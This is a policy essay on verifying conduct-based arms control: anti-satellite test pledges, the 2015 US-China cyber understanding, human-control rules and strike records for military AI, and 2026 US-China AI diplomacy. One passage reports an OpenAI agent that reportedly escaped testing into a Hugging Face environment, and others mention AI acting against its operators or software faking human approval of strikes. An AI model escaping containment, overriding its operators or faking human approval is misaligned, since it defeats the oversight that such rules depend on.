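Checking chips, weights or training records always reveals something about a state's AI industry to a rival. Vaynman and Volpe end their article by suggesting that, for technologies in the dead zone, states may do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities. This would avoid much of that disclosure, because monitors would watch for the effects of what a state does and would not need to know what it has developed or owns.

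The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. They think this risk may be tolerable because the approach avoids some of the detection and disclosure problems. That probably depends on how severe the damage is. A government that loses some blueprints to hackers can retaliate and carry on, but it may be unable to respond to a nuclear strike.

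Vaynman and Volpe discuss the idea in one paragraph and cite no cases. Two attempts to regulate conduct since 2015 are a partial test of it, because both concern technologies that Vaynman and Volpe place in the dead zone.

### Debris from satellite tests

After the superpowers failed to agree on a treaty against anti-satellite weapons, nobody tried a rule about conduct for a long time. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile, and the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter from the debris in their capsules. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth directly to their targets. More than 30 other countries made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment.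 Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

| Test | Approximate altitude | Fragments large enough to track |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 |
| United States, 2008 | 250 km | About 170 |
| India, 2019 | 280 km | About 130 |
| Russia, 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 |

The pledge avoids the question of how to tell an anti-satellite weapon from everything else, which troubled Cold War negotiators. The missile the United States fired in 2008 was a modified SM-3, a ship-based interceptor for defence against ballistic missiles. An inspector could not tell by looking at an SM-3 whether its owner would ever aim it at a satellite. Under the pledge this doesn't matter, because a breach is a launch followed by a cloud of fragments. Infrared satellites can detect the launch and several countries can track the fragments from the ground, so no inspector has to enter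 a factory.

The drawback is that the rule is very narrow, and it does more to protect satellites from debris than from weapons. A state that keeps the pledge can still build interceptors and fire them past a target or at an empty point in space. The pledge also doesn't cover lasers, jammers or spacecraft that maneuver close to other spacecraft.

There is little evidence yet that the pledge has changed anyone's behaviour. No country destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after the American announcement. But there were only four such tests in the 15 years before it, and at that rate three years without one would occur by chance about 45% of the time. Three of the four countries that carried them out have not made the pledge, and the fourth, the United States, had already shown that its interceptor worked. The case is good evidence that states can verify a rule of this kind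 without inspections, but much weaker evidence on whether the rule restrains a state that wants to test.

The pledge also shows the harm that can come from waiting for a violation. Everyone would know about a breach within hours, but fragments from a test as high as China's can stay in orbit for decades.

### Hacking for companies and hacking for governments

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced an understanding that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Ordinary espionage remained acceptable. That summer the United States had disclosed that hackers, whom officials suspected of working for China, had taken records on more than 20 million people from the government's personnel office. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence,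 said that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

The two countries therefore drew the line at purpose, which is hard to determine from the intrusion itself. Hacking a company to copy a jet engine design for the air force is ordinary espionage, but copying it for an airliner manufacturer breaks the understanding. The intrusion may be identical in both cases, and a single state-owned company may supply both customers. The victim might learn the purpose years later, when an engine closely resembling its own comes on the market.

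Intrusions fell for a while. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye examined 262 network compromises by 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests. The number of compromises active in any one month dropped from dozens in 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016.

It is difficult to credit the understanding with this decline, because FireEye dated it from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye also pointed to other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, public exposure of the hacking groups, and pressure from Washington. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and the White House was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

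Another possibility is that the hacking became harder to find. FireEye could count only what it detected, and a more professional service would leave fewer traces. CrowdStrike reported attempts on American technology and pharmaceutical firms that began the day after the announcement. By late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the understanding. Some of the hacking may have moved from the army to China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to the ministry with a long hacking campaign against companies.

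The most plausible explanation is probably that threats made easily detected commercial theft risky for a few years, while the understanding gave Beijing a way to cut back without losing face. When relations soured and the threat of further sanctions mattered less, the wording alone was not enough to maintain that restraint.

Vaynman and Volpe code cyber weapons as "Consideration but no agreement" from 1969 to 2020. That is reasonable if an agreement has to limit weapons, but they count the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as an agreement even though it restricted only conduct. By that standard, the 2015 understanding, which also restricted only conduct, might deserve a mention as a weak and informal exception in the dead zone.

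### How likely exposure has to be

A conduct rule works by threatening consequences afterwards. Suppose a government expects to gain *G* from a violation, *p* is the chance that others can prove it, and *L* is what the government would then lose. The threat deters only if

*p* × *L* > *G*

Suppose, for illustration, that a violation always gains the violator 10. If the chance of proving it is 95%, as it might be for a missile that shatters a satellite, a loss of 11 is enough to deter it. If the chance is 25%, as it might be for a theft whose purpose is unclear, the loss has to exceed 40. At 5% it has to exceed 200, and few governments can credibly threaten that over anything short of an attack.

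Sanctions and indictments can make *L* fairly large in peacetime. During a war, each side is already doing most of the harm it can to the other, so it has much less left to threaten. A rule about conduct in battle must therefore rely on other pressures, such as reprisals in kind, the opinion of allies, or a commander's fear of a later trial.

### A human decision leaves no trace

The most popular conduct rule for military AI is that a person must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, or of lethal force in general. As in Vaynman and Volpe's approach, the rule limits what a state does without restricting who may own a model. But their approach also depends on outsiders seeing the effects of a violation, and an attack has the same effects whether a person or an AI decided on it.

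| Rule | What outsiders can usually see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| No destructive missile tests against satellites | The launch and the debris | Very little that the rule depends on |
| No cyber theft to benefit companies | Some of the intrusions | Who receives the stolen files |
| A human must decide on lethal force | The strike | Whether a person or a program chose the target |

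An autonomous weapon, in the usual sense, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. As Lamberth and Scharre warned, it may differ from an ordinary weapon only in its software. If a drone finds and hits a moving truck after an enemy jams its radio link, software probably guided at least the last part of the flight. But a soldier may have picked out that truck before the link failed and left only the chase to the software. Signs that a drone steered itself are therefore only weak evidence that no human chose the target.

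The rule is also easy to follow in name only. If a single officer had approved all 1,000 strikes reported from the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, they would have had 86 seconds for each. Fifty officers working at the same time could have had more than an hour for each. The side under attack could not tell these arrangements apart, and a treaty that required only "human approval" would permit both.

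#### Keeping a record of each strike

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann proposed that armies keep tamper-proof records of each engagement as evidence, including what the operator saw and did. The state would keep the records and deposit only their cryptographic hashes, which would stop an army from fabricating records after a scandal to show that the operator had acted conscientiously. Engineers now propose similar commitments for AI training runs.

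Keeping records would not stop an army from faking human approval at the time. A program can press the approval button, or a tired lieutenant can press it every two seconds. Good records would at least reveal the lieutenant's pace, and thousands of approvals at that pace are hard to present as decisions.

The proposal's main attraction is that it changes what counts as a violation. A strike without a deposited hash would be a breach whether a person or an AI model had chosen the target. The people under attack know roughly how many strikes there were, so investigators could notice that 100 hashes were missing without examining the weapon's software.

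Disclosure becomes a problem again when one party asks to see another's record of a strike, because the video reveals what the army's sensors can see and how it picks its targets, which an enemy would want to know. A neutral panel might review the material in private, or a sealed computer might report only whether a person approved the strike and how long they took. A state might accept either arrangement for one notorious incident after a war, but it is hard to imagine two armies using one while they are fighting each other.

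#### The Geneva decision

Governments have debated autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since the mid-2010s. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has a 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

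This is a decision to write rules, so it doesn't yet restrict any weapon, but the two-year deadline is a real change after 13 years of discussion. The laser ban came from the same forum, but few armies badly wanted lasers built to blind people. Drones that can keep searching for targets when the enemy jams their radio links are much more useful. Negotiators will have to decide whether to rely on states' own assurances or ask for something like Gubrud and Altmann's records.

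#### Leaving AI out of the rule

Negotiators can avoid the problem of hidden software by forbidding an effect, whatever caused it. A ban on attacks that shut down hospitals, for instance, applies whether the attacker uses a human hacker, an AI agent or a bomb, so nobody has to establish how the attacker wrote the code. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, endorsed a voluntary norm of this type against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime.

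Rules about effects don't apply until harm occurs. In 2023 Microsoft and several governments reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of American infrastructure operators. Such access does no damage by itself and may serve either to spy or to prepare for sabotage, so it would not violate a rule about effects until someone used it to cause harm, such as a blackout. Such a rule would also do nothing about dangers from the model itself, such as an AI system that acts against its own operators.

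### What Washington and Beijing have said

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, apparently with different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the dialogue largely as another way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, saw it as a specialised channel for managing risks.

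That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was one sentence in a summit readout that did not define control or include any means of checking it.

The diplomacy picked up again in 2026. In May, after the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, as CFR's *Trump wraps China visit* reports. In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, American officials proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments then published closely matching statements about a dialogue and an incident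 channel. The American statement is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because President Trump dislikes the older term.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. This time the accounts differ more.

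| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | An "SI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents. Xi also said that AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi said the countries should coordinate on safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control |

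The Chinese remarks in September come from *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The official readout for Shenzhen, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes the sentence about human control to Xi and does not mention military decisions. Bessent made the claim about those decisions to CNBC the following day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

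Beijing may have agreed in private and preferred not to publish the details, but the only public evidence for a specific military commitment is one American official's description of a conversation. There is much stronger evidence that both governments endorse human control as a general principle.

Bessent's wording is vague. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Read literally, this means that the software makes the decision and a person takes part in some unspecified way. The 2024 sentence was more specific, since it named one decision that humans must control. Bessent also did not say what makes an action major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026)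 notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

#### Confidence-building or arms control

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, suggests judging the September dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and may reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan argues that the two steps are not arms control because they would not restrain either country's work on AI or alter the balance between them, and they include no enforcement or verification.

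A hotline doesn't limit anything, so the parties can run one without having to tell permitted from prohibited AI. The September steps therefore don't seem to count against Vaynman and Volpe's forecast that efforts to control AI will fail. The Shenzhen statement is closer to a rule, since it would forbid something if both governments backed it, but it has no more verification than the hotline.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is somewhat more optimistic, suggesting that agreements might be easier to reach on AI in the nuclear domain than on other AI or nuclear questions. It describes a bleak year for nuclear treaties, in which New START expired in February with no successor and the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus on an outcome document. But it also reports that concern about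 AI has already led to modest progress outside the usual formats. Its suggestion is plausible mainly because no leader is keen to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### What promises without verification can do

The simplest use of an unverified promise is to set expectations. When the American official complained in 2018 that China had gone beyond the bounds of the cyber understanding, the official could cite limits that both sides had accepted. Without those limits, the official could only have complained that China was spying, as every great power does. A shared statement about human control over nuclear weapons could likewise provide grounds for complaint if a leak or a defector produced evidence of a violation.

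Talks can also lead to stricter agreements. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts in the two governments, who would share information about how they assess and reduce the risks of AI models, without trading concessions. Once this contact has restored a minimum of trust, the governments might agree on red lines and restrictions on releasing models. This approach is slow, but verification tools take years to develop anyway, and it helps if the two sides have debated what an evaluation means before anything depends on the result.

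The most immediate benefit may be fewer dangerous misunderstandings. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Had the agent landed in a Chinese government network, it would have looked to officials there like an American cyberattack. Telling an accident from an attack is another problem of distinguishability, and an incident channel lets the country responsible supply information that the victim lacks. That country could also pass off an attack as an accident, though the excuse would quickly lose credibility if repeated.

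EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing mechanism that draws on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They find that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

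The same maritime talks show how fragile these arrangements are. China cancelled them in August 2022 to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from the US defence secretary. A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way when it was most needed. Unofficial contacts have sometimes been more durable. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026) says that the institution's long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University has survived on "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

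#### Restraining only the honest party

Critics argue that unverified promises bind only governments that intend to keep them. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on an AI treaty, as the Soviet Union did on the Biological Weapons Convention. The honest party would then be worse off, because it would have given up the capability and become less vigilant.

How much this matters depends on what a government gives up by complying honestly. A government that keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons also protects itself against a software error that starts a war, even if its rival cheats. The same is broadly true of forgoing destructive anti-satellite tests, since a country's own spacecraft have to fly through the debris. Because such promises require little that a sensible government would not do on its own, they are safe to sign but change less.

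The objection is much stronger for autonomous weapons in combat. An army that waits for human approval needs a working radio link and loses time on every shot, while an enemy that has secretly dropped the requirement has neither problem. If both sides believe that this delay decides battles, each will suspect the other of cheating, and neither can use its strikes to prove that it complied. Such a rule would need either convincing records or weapons whose hardware requires a person to act before they can fire.
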